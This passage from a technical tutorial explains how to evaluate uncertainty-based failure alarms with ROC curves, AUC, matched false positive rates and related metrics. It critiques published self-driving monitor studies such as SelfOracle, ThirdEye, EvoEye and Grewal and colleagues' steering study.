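Each column's height is also the share of unsafe states that score higher than that column's safe state. The average height is therefore the chance that a random unsafe state scores higher than a random safe one. Counting the 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one unsafe and one safe state confirms this. The unsafe states at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all six safe states, the one at 0.55 outscores five, and the one at 0.3 outscores two, so the unsafe state scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs.

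With unsafe scores $u_i$ and safe scores $s_j$, the general formula is

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf 1[u_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[u_i=s_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The double sum is a much older statistic, the Mann–Whitney U. As *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) explains, sorting the scores first is far quicker than comparing every pair. A test with 100 unsafe moments and 99,900 safe ones has almost ten million pairs.

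An AUC of 0.79 means that a randomly chosen unsafe moment has a 79% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one, not that the alarm is right 79% of the time. A car has to judge each moment on its own rather than pick the unsafe one from such a pair. The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, which is one way it can favour the wrong estimator.

Suppose the safe state at 0.7 had instead tied with an unsafe state at 0.8. The curve would then run diagonally from (0, 1/4) to (1/6, 2/4), the tied pair would count half, and the AUC would be 18.5/24, or 0.77. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) describes this as the most widely adopted treatment of ties. A program that always put the unsafe state first would report 19/24, and one that put the safe state first would report 18/24. The diagonal lies midway between these extremes, as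 Provost and Fawcett point out in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*.

A single tie has little effect on the AUC, but if an estimator gave every state the same score, the first program would return an AUC of 1 instead of the correct 0.5. Scores that count votes tie very often. If five networks each vote "left" or "right", the only possible splits are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, so thousands of frames share three scores.

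### Only the order counts

The algorithm uses the scores only to sort the cases, so any change that preserves their order leaves the curve unchanged. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, count this among the reasons for the method's popularity. Variance and standard deviation give the same curve, and entropy gives the same curve in nats as in bits. Variance in square degrees, entropy and mutual information can therefore share a plot, although a variance of 0.67 and an entropy of 0.67 are not comparable and each threshold remains in its estimator's own units.

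Combining scores over time can easily change their order by accident. Suppose one window of driving contains two frames with variances of 0 and 16, and another contains two frames with variances of 7 and 7. The first window has the higher average variance, 8 against 7, but the lower average standard deviation, 2 against 2.65. Taking the square root after averaging would have preserved the order given by the average variances.

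The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a good curve can't show that the scores are correct probabilities. Dividing every score in the ten-state example by ten leaves the curve and its AUC unchanged. But if the scores are treated as probabilities of danger, the expected number of unsafe states falls from 4.8 to 0.48, while the actual number is four. An alarm with a fixed threshold of 0.5 flags four states with the original scores and none with the new ones.

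Calibration means matching scores to observed frequencies, so that about 70% of states with a score near 0.7 turn out to be unsafe. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, notes that a model with a favourable ROC curve may still need calibration. Calibration also depends on the base rate, which the ROC curve does not reflect. A score that corresponds to a 70% chance of danger in a test with many crashes corresponds to a much lower chance on a road where crashes are rare.

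### The diagonal and the curves below it

If a score is unrelated to danger, every threshold flags the same share of unsafe states as of safe ones. TPR then equals FPR, and the curve follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with an AUC of 0.5. For example, flagging 30% of states at random gives the point (0.3, 0.3). In a small test, the curve of such a score will deviate from the diagonal in either direction by chance.

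A score with an AUC of 0.5 can still be useful. Suppose half the failures get the highest scores, while the other half are confident mistakes and get the lowest. The curve goes straight up to (0, 0.5), right to (1, 0.5) and up again to (1, 1), so the AUC is 0.5. Yet a high threshold catches half the failures with no false alarms.

A curve that lies well below the diagonal throughout means the positives tend to score lower than the negatives. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) found several such curves in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*. Proximal policy optimization is a reinforcement-learning method, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A policy network chooses the actions, and a value network estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers obtained four predictions from each network and used their spread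 as the uncertainty score.

The positives are unfamiliar states rather than unsafe ones, so their labels don't depend on whether the simulated body was about to fall. They come from simulations of bodies that run, walk or swim, in which the trained agent acted after the gravity, friction or limb size was changed. Each curve compares about 2,000 of these states with 2,000 ordinary ones.

The AUCs for the spread of the value estimates were:

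| Source of the four predictions | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Dropconnect (drops connections instead of units) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Masksembles (four fixed, overlapping parts of one network) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

For Ant, a four-legged body, the ensemble gave an unfamiliar state a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one only 17% of the time. Bykovets and colleagues call this kind of curve particularly dangerous because the model is more confident in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. An alarm based on this score would be least likely to go off where the agent had the least experience.

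Reversing a score is reasonable only if there is an explanation for why safe states tend to score as more uncertain than unsafe ones, and the reversed score also works on fresh data. Reversal turns an AUC of 0.17 into 0.83, but it would also turn the ensemble's 0.93 in Swimmer into 0.07, and an engineer with a new robot can't know beforehand which case the robot will resemble.

Part of the explanation is that the ensemble agents performed badly at the task, with an average reward of 989 in Ant against 5,190 for a standard agent. The researchers warn that the ensemble curves could be invalid for this reason. The 0.97 in Walker2d is also weak evidence that the estimator works well, since that agent's policy had collapsed and its ordinary states hardly varied. In Ant, the spread of the value estimates also rose when the body lost contact with the floor, as it does at the start of every episode,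 so the score partly measured something other than familiarity.

Training the ensemble members entirely separately gave worse results. In the four environments where Bykovets and colleagues tried this, the AUCs for value estimates were 0.34, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.33. Each reinforcement-learning agent learns from the states its own behaviour leads to, so separately trained agents develop different habits and probably disagree widely even about ordinary states. Separate training makes ensembles work well for steering, but the members of a steering ensemble all learn from the same recordings.

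Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, counted real failures as the positives and found a curve close to the diagonal. They averaged the entropy of OpenVLA's movement choices over each whole run on ten long simulated tasks. The AUC was 0.51 on one half of the runs and 0.47 on the other, about what random guessing would give. According to them, many failed runs look confident except for a brief spike near the onset of failure, and averaging hides that spike. Taking the single highest value did even worse, because successful runs have harmless spikes too. They got better results by averaging over short windows, taking the highest window average in each run, and giving extra weight to moments when the robot's movements switched direction.

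### The convex hull

Even a good curve usually has dents. In the ten-state example, the curve runs flat from (1/6, 3/4) to (4/6, 3/4), where the threshold passes three safe states in a row. The convex hull follows the path of a string stretched over the top of the curve. Its corners here are (0, 0), (0, 1/2), (1/6, 3/4), (4/6, 1) and (1, 1). The area under the hull is 21/24, or 0.875, compared with 19/24 under the curve itself.

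An alarm can reach any point on the hull by choosing at random between two thresholds. Suppose an operator will accept an FPR of at most 42%. The best single threshold within that limit, 0.52, catches 75% of the unsafe states at an FPR of 16.7%. A threshold of 0.25 catches all of them, but its FPR is 66.7%. If a coin toss decides which of the two to use for each state, the expected TPR is 87.5% and the expected FPR is 41.7%.

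The hull is useful even without randomizing between thresholds, which few engineers would do in a car. The expected loss from an alarm's errors is a weighted sum of its miss rate and its FPR, which is always lowest at a corner of the hull. A threshold below the hull therefore never minimizes the expected loss, whatever the base rate and however the errors are weighted. Provost and Fawcett use this to compare several classifiers at once by drawing one hull over all their curves. A classifier whose curve never touches the common hull can be discarded. The exception is when the operator has a hard limit on the FPR and can't randomize between thresholds, in which case the best available point may lie below the hull.

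Dents also reveal something about the scores. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a curve has none exactly when a higher score never means a lower chance of the event. The flat stretch in the example breaks this rule, since the state at 0.3 is unsafe while those at 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5 are safe. A procedure called pooling adjacent violators removes the dents by merging neighbouring scores until the share of unsafe states never falls as the score rises:

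| Original scores | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share unsafe, used as the new score | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The curve of the new scores is the hull, and the new scores match the observed frequencies, so the procedure also calibrates them. With only ten states, though, it mostly makes the scores look better than they are. For example, it treats any score of 0.8 or more as certain danger, based on two cases. The hull always looks at least as good as the curve because the analyst draws it after seeing the labels, and some of the dents it smooths over are noise.

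### An early test on a steering network

A 2018 study by Michelmore and colleagues was an early use of ROC curves to judge uncertainty scores for a self-driving controller. They divided the range of steering angles into 200 intervals and drove at about 15 miles per hour in the Udacity simulator, which Grewal and colleagues also used six years later. Michelmore's team held out a random 20% of their 24,496 camera images for testing and trained on the rest.

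They adapted PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, in two ways. One version output a steering angle directly, and the other output a probability for each quarter-degree interval. Neither drove well. The first averaged about two crashes per lap, and the second averaged between zero and one.

Each image went through the network 128 times with dropout, in one batch. An ordinary desktop computer could do this as fast as the simulator sent frames, about six per second. The first network's score was the predictive variance. The second network's scores were entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that disagree with the most common answer.

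They then labelled 200 random test images by hand. A program drew a straight line from the centre of the car at the angle the network had predicted, about as far as the car would travel in three seconds. If the line ended off the road, the image was labelled unsafe. This is a rather strict label, because the network gets a new image six times a second and can correct itself long before the three seconds are up.

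Variance had an AUC of 0.64, only a little better than guessing. Mutual information reached 0.77, the best of the three scores from the second network. If the scores of safe and unsafe images both followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be about half a standard deviation apart for variance and about one standard deviation apart for mutual information.

Michelmore and colleagues chose a threshold with a high TPR because a missed danger can lead to a crash. Their threshold was a mutual information of 0.612, at which the alarm flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones.

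For the second test, they let the car drive until it crashed, took the score from a set number of seconds before the crash, and compared it with scores from the same interval before moments of normal driving. They drew curves for mutual information at 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds ahead, each with a quarter of a second included on either side. Three seconds worked best, and a threshold of 0.501 gave a TPR of 73% and an FPR of 28%.

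The study's procedure was sensible, and its curves show that the scores had some relation to danger, but not that mutual information is a better estimator than variance. The AUCs of 0.64 and 0.77 come from different networks that drove differently. Each label also depended on the network's own predicted angle, so the set of unsafe images could differ between the networks. The fair comparison is among the three scores from the second network, where mutual information performed best.

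The error rates are probably optimistic too, because the researchers picked each threshold on the same data they used to measure its performance, and picked the three-second horizon after seeing all the curves. The area under straight lines from (0.28, 0.81) to (0, 0) and (1, 1) is already 0.765, so the other thresholds add almost nothing to the AUC of 0.77. The chosen point may well be a chance peak in the curve that would shrink on new images. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their threshold on one half of the runs and testing it on the other, and Grewal and colleagues avoided it by setting theirs from ordinary laps.

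Even if the reported results are accurate, the alarm missed 19% of the unsafe images, and 27% of the crashes at three seconds. Its false alarms would be a bigger problem. At six frames a second, an FPR of 28% means about 100 flagged frames per minute of safe driving. This rate also weakens the study's most encouraging observation, that in four of the first five crashes the score first crossed the threshold between 6.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. In seven seconds of safe driving, about 12 of the 42 frames would cross the threshold anyway.

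## Comparing estimators at the same false positive rate

Lowering any estimator's threshold catches more unsafe images but also flags more safe ones. An alarm that flags 28% of safe images should catch many unsafe ones, since flagging images at random at that rate would catch 28% of them. Two estimators' true positive rates should therefore be compared at the same false positive rate.

Two invented estimators, A and B, show how far wrong such a ranking can go. Both score the same 100 unsafe and 1,000 safe windows of driving. Their ROC curves run in straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through these points:

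| FPR | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR of A | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| TPR of B | 10% | 35% | 80% | 98% |

At an FPR of 1%, A catches 40 unsafe windows and B catches 10. At an FPR of 10%, A catches 65 and B catches 50, so A is the better estimator at both settings. But suppose A's designers choose a strict threshold with an FPR of 1%, and B's designers choose a looser one with an FPR of 10%. B then looks better, with 50 catches to A's 40, because its threshold allows 100 false alarms instead of 10.

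Two estimators can be compared at different FPRs if one catches more unsafe states and also raises fewer false alarms. Lowering that estimator's threshold until its FPR matches the other's can't reduce the number of unsafe states it catches, so it would still catch more at that FPR, though the other could catch more at other FPRs. In every other case, the estimators need to be compared at the same FPR.

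### Matching the false alarms

A matched comparison sets each estimator's threshold to give the same FPR and then compares the TPRs.

1. Choose the FPR from the false alarms that users can bear. If a car judges one ten-second window at a time and its driver would put up with two false alarms an hour, that is 2 windows in 360, or an FPR of about 0.56%.
2. Run every estimator on the safe cases in a calibration set, a group of labelled cases kept apart from the test. Set each threshold at the matching quantile of that estimator's own scores.
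3. Leave the thresholds alone and run the test. Report both the TPR and the FPR that each estimator actually reached.

With $n$ safe calibration cases and a target FPR of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th lowest score. For 1,000 safe windows and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 951st lowest score, which leaves 49 windows above it. A target of 1% requires at least 99 safe cases, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999.

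Sameni writes the ROC curve itself in this form. If $F_s$ and $F_u$ give the share of safe and unsafe scores below a given value, then

$$\text{TPR}(\alpha) = 1 - F_u\!\left(F_s^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right).$$

The inner function finds the score that a share $\alpha$ of safe cases exceed, and the outer function counts the unsafe cases below that score.

The FPR in the test will differ somewhat from the target, partly by chance and partly because the test conditions may differ from those of the calibration set, so the third step includes both rates. An analyst can also read the two TPRs off the test curves at an FPR of exactly 5%. This is fine for ranking estimators, but it sets the thresholds using the test labels, so it slightly overstates the performance to expect in use.

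An estimator that gives only a few distinct scores may be unable to match a chosen false positive rate, such as 5%. If five networks vote, flagging only the 3–2 splits might give a rate of 2%, and adding the 4–1 splits might give 12%, with no threshold that gives a rate in between. It is then better to compare the estimators at 2% and at 12% than to treat either rate as close to 5%.

### Fixing the TPR instead

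Another option is to fix the TPR, often at 95%, and compare the FPRs. Each estimator's threshold is then the score that 95% of unsafe cases reach or exceed. This suits systems whose designers know what miss rate they will accept, because it shows how often each estimator raises false alarms at that miss rate.

A reaches a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 75%, and B does so at 45%. A reaches a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 5%, compared with 13% for B. B is therefore much better when nearly all unsafe windows must be detected, although few drivers would leave on an alarm that went off in 45% of safe windows.

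Matching estimators on the TPR has the practical drawback of requiring unsafe cases to set the threshold. With 100 unsafe cases, the threshold for a TPR of 95% depends on the scores of the five or six that look safest. Matching on the FPR requires only safe cases, which are usually plentiful, to set the threshold.

The ROC curves of A and B cross at a false positive rate (FPR) of 17.5%, where both estimators flag 72.5% of the unsafe windows. At 50 false alarms (an FPR of 5%), A flags 60 unsafe windows and B flags 35. At 200 false alarms (an FPR of 20%), A flags 75 and B flags 80. Neither estimator is better in general, and the choice between them depends on how harmful a miss is.

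### SelfOracle and its thresholds

Many driving studies give every method the same nominal setting, such as "5% false alarms in ordinary driving", and treat the results as comparable. Results from SelfOracle, an influential early alarm, show that methods with the same nominal setting can have different actual false positive rates.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, which monitors the road images and doesn't use the steering network. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trained on ordinary drives. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels can serve as an unfamiliarity score.

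The researchers set a threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from ordinary driving. In their worked example, the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is 0.038 and only 1% of ordinary images should have an error above about 0.065.

The SelfOracle paper tests several ways of rebuilding the image and compares SelfOracle with DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures how far an image lies from the training images. Every method had the same target false positive rate of 5%. The test drives included rain, snow, fog and darkness.

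| Method | AUC | TPR | FPR in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% |
| LSTM, which predicts each image from earlier ones | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 9.7% |

The variational autoencoder's TPR is almost eight times the LSTM's, but most of that difference probably comes from the thresholds. Their AUCs are nearly equal, and the LSTM raised a seventeenth as many false alarms per safe window. In ordinary driving the LSTM raised no false alarms, although the setting allowed 5%, so the gamma curve apparently fitted its errors poorly.

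The comparison with DeepRoad is much sounder, since the FPRs of 11.9% and 9.7% are close. At a stricter setting, the variational autoencoder caught 55.9% of the failures with an FPR of 5.2%, while DeepRoad caught 20.9% with a higher FPR of 6.3%, so the difference in FPR doesn't explain the autoencoder's advantage. However, the researchers had to rebuild DeepRoad themselves because its code wasn't public.

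Even these FPRs have different denominators. The researchers assumed that the first alarm would start a recovery, so they left out any false alarms that directly followed an earlier one. This left 8,649 safe windows for the variational autoencoder, compared with 16,242 for a method that never sounded an alarm. If all the omitted windows were false alarms, as the description implies, the autoencoder flagged about 53% of the safe windows rather than 11.9%. Counting each run of false alarms once is reasonable for a car that reacts to the first alarm, but the definition of the FPR has to include this rule before anyone can compare estimators at the same FPR.

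### The steering study: 265 failures, four methods

Grewal and colleagues compared dropout and ensembles with SelfOracle and a newer alarm, ThirdEye. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) derives its alarm from attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. The map highlights the lane edges on an ordinary road, but attention often drifts to the background before a failure. The version that Grewal and colleagues tested scores how much the map changes from one frame to the next. Andrea Stocco and Paolo Tonella worked on all three studies, which use the same simulator and some of the same recordings.

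The 265 failures came from three sets of drives. The first had extreme weather, with large changes in light. The second had milder rain, fog and snow, each at ten intensities. The third had sunny weather, but the steering networks had deliberately introduced faults, such as a badly chosen training setting. Grewal's team tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles, and used AUC to pick the three best of each to report in detail.

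They again used a gamma distribution to set the thresholds from sunny driving. They tried five thresholds for each method, ranging from one that ordinary driving should exceed in 5% of windows to one that it should exceed in 0.001%. They then reported each method's results at the threshold where it performed best.

| Method | Expected false alarms in sunny driving | Precision | TPR | $F_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
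| Dropout, 32 passes | 1% | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.1% | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 5% | 24% | 88% | 66% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The $F_3$ score combines precision and the TPR, with more weight on the TPR. All figures are averages over the three sets and over detection windows one, two and three seconds before the failure.

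The paper doesn't list FPRs, and its two descriptions of the false positives are hard to reconcile. One passage has them counted on sunny laps, another has precision measured in abnormal conditions. But precision and TPR together give the number of false alarms per failure:

$$\frac{FP}{\text{failures}} = \text{TPR}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} .$$

If all four methods were tested on the same safe windows, this number is proportional to the FPR and can be used in its place. The figures below are approximate because they are calculated from averages.

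| Method | Extreme weather: TPR, false alarms per 100 failures | Moderate weather | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 96%, 340 | 83%, 236 | 95%, 56 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 0 | 90%, 9 | 93%, 2 |
| SelfOracle | 95%, 37 | 84%, 107 | 57%, 31 |
| ThirdEye | 94%, 401 | 75%, 550 | 95%, 126 |

The ensemble performed best in bad weather, even though the methods were not compared at the same false positive rate. In both kinds of bad weather it caught more failures than any other method and raised fewer false alarms, so it would still lead if its threshold were lowered to match the false alarms of any other method in the table. On the planted faults, dropout and ThirdEye caught 95% of failures and the ensemble caught 93%, but dropout raised nearly 30 times as many false alarms as the ensemble. An ensemble of ten networks caught 95% of those failures with a precision of 100%.

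The ranking of dropout and SelfOracle doesn't hold at equal false positive rates. On average, dropout caught 92% of failures and SelfOracle 79%, but dropout also raised about three times as many false alarms. In moderate weather, SelfOracle caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms. In extreme weather, it caught one percentage point less with about a ninth of the false alarms, so it would very likely do better at an equal false positive rate there too. On the planted faults, dropout caught far more, with less than twice the false alarms, probably because a faulty network can drive off a familiar road, which an alarm that looks only for unfamiliar images would miss. The nearly equal $F_3$ scores of 76% and 75% don't show these differences.

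Two choices make all the results look slightly better than they should. The researchers chose each method's threshold using the same failures on which they reported its results. They also used existing recordings, so the ensemble apparently scored images from drives in which a different network was steering. For the planted faults, this means the ensemble was monitoring another network, so its success doesn't show that a faulty network's own uncertainty would reveal the fault.

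### The order of SelfOracle and ThirdEye

In the 2022 study, Stocco and colleagues set ThirdEye and SelfOracle to a 5% false positive rate and tested them on 349 failures. ThirdEye caught 99% of the failures with a precision of 44%, and SelfOracle caught 86% with a precision of 31%. Their $F_3$ scores were 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle. In the steering study two years later, SelfOracle scored higher, with 75% to ThirdEye's 66%.

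SelfOracle's move from the 5% setting to the stricter 1% setting would explain its higher precision, but not the rise in its TPR on the extreme-weather drives from 87% to 95%. A stricter threshold can't catch more failures in the same data. Grewal's team had also replaced windows of 15 frames with windows that followed each recording's actual frame rate, and they say that this altered the results of both older methods. The choice of window thus appears to have mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

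Later work still uses SelfOracle as a baseline at its nominal setting. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), which looks for risky moments to generate new tests from, trained it on 151 images, about eight seconds of driving, and again allowed 5% false alarms in ordinary conditions. The original researchers had collected more than 120,000 training images, so a SelfOracle trained on 151 would be a weak baseline at any threshold.

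### A matched test from 2026

The ensemble result still has no matched replication on the same failures, but a newer study, *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), makes a matched comparison between a relative of SelfOracle and other alarms. The study ran Apollo, Baidu's complete open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator and counted a frame as unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds.

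The researchers' monitor reads the messages that pass between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software, and learns from recorded collisions. They compared it with an autoencoder in the style of SelfOracle, which reads the same messages but learns only from safe drives, and with two hand-written rules. One rule uses the time to collision, and the other, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance. For each method, they set thresholds on a validation set for target false positive rates of 5% and 1%, then applied them unchanged to the test.

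They report precision rather than the FPR reached, but their counts of safe and unsafe frames are enough to work it out. These are the results at an unprotected intersection for the 5% target:

| Method | TPR | FPR reached | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEye | 64.8% | 4.8% | 0.918 |
| Time to collision | 35.0% | 6.0% | 0.857 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 8.7% | 0.714 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.506 |

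The methods ended up with different FPRs, but this doesn't affect the ranking of the top three, because each had a higher TPR and a lower FPR than the next. In a highway test with cars cutting in, EvoEye and the autoencoder both had FPRs near 7%, with TPRs of 48.9% and 11.1% respectively. Only EvoEye learned from collisions, so the autoencoder's low TPR doesn't show how well methods of its kind can do.

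The thresholds were matched at an FPR of 5% per frame, but the FPR per drive was much higher. The intersection test had 99 drives with a collision and 33 without. The published precision implies that EvoEye raised at least one alarm in about 26 of the 33 safe drives (79%), and that the time-to-collision rule did so in all 33 (100%). If users will experience false alarms drive by drive, the thresholds have to be matched on the FPR per drive.

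Some studies leave out the FPR altogether. *Centaur* compares its uncertainty scores by TPR and accuracy. From those two numbers a reader can recover the FPR only by knowing the base rate $\pi$:

$$\text{FPR} = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy}-\pi\,\text{TPR}}{1-\pi}.$$

### What one-number summaries say about A and B

Researchers like to rank estimators by a single number, but the many available metrics don't all rank A and B in the same order. In this table, one window in eleven is unsafe, as in the example.

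| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.846 | 0.858 |
| Mean TPR for FPRs up to 5% | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Mean TPR for FPRs up to 20% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| Best $F_3$ | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| H-measure with symmetric costs | 0.34 | 0.13 |

AUC is the unweighted mean TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. Up to an FPR of 50%, A has the larger area under its curve (0.371, against 0.363 for B). B's area is larger only when FPRs above 61% are included. B's higher AUC therefore depends on thresholds at which the alarm would sound in most safe windows.

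The partial AUC covers only a chosen range of FPRs. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the mean TPR over the range, as in the table. This leaves out the useless part of the curve, but the analyst has to justify the limits. The mean can also hide differences at individual FPRs. For FPRs up to 20%, A has the higher mean, but B catches more unsafe states at 20%. A two-way partial AUC also sets a minimum TPR. An engineer who already knows which FPR the users will accept can compare the estimators' TPRs at that FPR instead.

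Many robot studies report balanced accuracy, which describes a single threshold, so comparing estimators by it mostly compares how well people chose the thresholds. Sameni shows that balanced accuracy equals the area under two straight lines joining the operating point to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The true AUC can lie anywhere from $\text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR})$ to $1-\text{FPR}(1-\text{TPR})$, and balanced accuracy is halfway between these limits. In the SelfOracle test, the variational autoencoder has a balanced accuracy of 0.83 and the LSTM 0.55, although their AUCs differ by less than 0.01. From the LSTM's operating point alone, its AUC could have been anything from 0.10 to 0.99.

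The $F_\beta$ score has the same problem and adds another. With $\beta=3$ it is

$$F_3=\frac{10\,TP}{10\,TP+9\,FN+FP},$$

so a missed failure weighs nine times as much as a false alarm. Grewal and colleagues chose it because misses are so expensive in driving, which is sensible. But nine is simply the square of three, and nobody has shown that it is the right price for a car that leaves the road.

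$F_3$ also depends on the base rate. B has the better score when one window in eleven is unsafe. When only one in a thousand is unsafe, A's best $F_3$ is 0.21 and B's is 0.06, although neither ROC curve has changed. If half the windows are unsafe, an alarm that flags every window gets an $F_3$ of 0.91.

This happened in the intersection test. The time-to-collision rule raised an alarm in all 132 drives, yet its $F_1$ score (with $\beta=1$) for whole drives was 0.857, close to EvoEye's 0.879. Three quarters of the drives ended in a collision, so three quarters of the rule's alarms counted as correct.

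### The argument over AUC when danger is rare

Critics often say AUC is misleading when positives are rare, and recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead. That curve plots precision against the TPR, which is also called recall. A reader who saw only the AUC of SelfOracle's variational autoencoder, 0.924, would expect a far more usable alarm. Its precision-recall area was only 0.320, and at its 5% setting 72% of its alarms were false.

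McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, defend AUC. They point out that how high a number looks has no bearing on which of two models is better. They then work out how the two areas differ. Take each unsafe case's score $u$ as a threshold, and let $R(u)$ be the share of all cases that would raise an alarm there. With base rate $\pi$,

$$\text{AUC}=1-\mathbb E_u[\text{FPR}(u)],\qquad \text{PR area}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb E_u\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(u)}{R(u)}\right].$$

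AUC weights every false positive equally. The precision-recall area divides by $R(u)$, which is small at high thresholds, so it gives much more weight to false positives with high scores.

The ten states from the hand-drawn curve give an AUC of 19/24 and a precision-recall area, computed as average precision, of 0.81. A safe state at 0.7 ranks just above an unsafe one at 0.55, and a safe state at 0.35 ranks just above an unsafe one at 0.3. Swapping either pair raises the AUC to 20/24. The precision-recall area rises to 0.875 if the upper pair is swapped, but only to 0.83 if the lower pair is. For an operator who must catch all four unsafe states, only the lower swap helps, because it cuts the FPR needed from 67% to 50%.

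McDermott's team conclude that rarity shouldn't decide the choice between AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve. They recommend AUC when misses are much worse than false alarms, because the operator will then use a low threshold, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are worse. They also prove that, under certain conditions, improving the precision-recall area favours groups with a higher base rate. In one simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by precision-recall area made the ranking within the rarer group worse. The same could happen in a driving test that mixes snowstorms with clear days, where the estimator could get better at flagging failures in snow but worse at flagging the rare failures on clear days.

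"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" disputes the widespread belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than the area under the ROC curve when positives are rare. A search of more than 1.5 million papers, aided by a language model, found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

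McDermott and colleagues' proof about what each area rewards is convincing, but their advice to use AUC when misses are very harmful doesn't carry over easily to driving. It assumes that harmful misses lead to a low threshold. An estimator in a car scores thousands of moments an hour, nearly all of them safe, so even an FPR of a few percent can make an alarm unbearable, however bad a crash would be. The threshold then has to stay high, and A is the better choice despite its lower AUC. McDermott and colleagues don't object to showing the curves, and they regard both areas mainly as tools for comparing models before anyone knows how the models will be used. Someone with a fixed limit on false alarms already knows this.

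Plotting the FPR on a logarithmic axis also helps for alarms of this kind. On a linear axis, FPRs below 1% take up only the leftmost 1% of the plot, where A's fourfold lead over B is hard to see.

The statistician David Hand made a different objection to AUC in 2009. If the operator always picks the best threshold for the costs at hand, AUC amounts to an average of the expected loss over many possible costs. But the weights in that average depend on the estimator's own scores, so two estimators with different scores face different assumptions about what errors cost. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes the weights in advance. Let a false alarm cost $c$ and a miss $1-c$. Then

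$$H = 1-\frac{\int_0^1 L(c)\,w(c)\,dc}{\int_0^1 L_0(c)\,w(c)\,dc},$$

where $L(c)$ is the smallest expected loss that any threshold can achieve, and $L_0(c)$ is the loss from the better of two trivial policies, always sounding the alarm or never sounding it. The weights $w(c)$ are the same for every estimator.

Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that AUC is coherent if one doesn't assume that the best threshold is always used. When the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, the expected loss depends only on the AUC and the base rate. This justifies AUC mathematically, but engineers don't set a car's alarm threshold that way.

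The H-measure's weakness is the choice of $w(c)$. Hand first suggested $w(c)=6c(1-c)$, which peaks where the two errors are equally serious. This gives A an H of 0.34 and B only 0.13. But it puts less than 3% of the weight on situations in which a miss is more than nine times as serious as a false alarm, and most realistic situations for a car are like that. Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos later proposed a default that follows the base rate, so that errors on the rarer class are treated as more serious. That is closer to what a safety engineer would want, although the rarity of a crash doesn't determine how much harm it does.

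## Choosing a threshold when a miss costs far more than a false alarm

AUC and the H-measure average over many possible weightings of misses against false alarms. An engineer who has to set one alarm can instead estimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and how often danger occurs, then use both estimates to find the point on the ROC curve with the lowest expected loss.

### Expected cost and the equal-cost line

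A case is unsafe with probability $\pi$, the base rate, and the alarm then misses it with probability $1-\text{TPR}$. It is safe with probability $1-\pi$, and the alarm then flags it with probability FPR. The expected cost per case is therefore

$$\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,c_{\text{false}}\,\text{FPR}.$$

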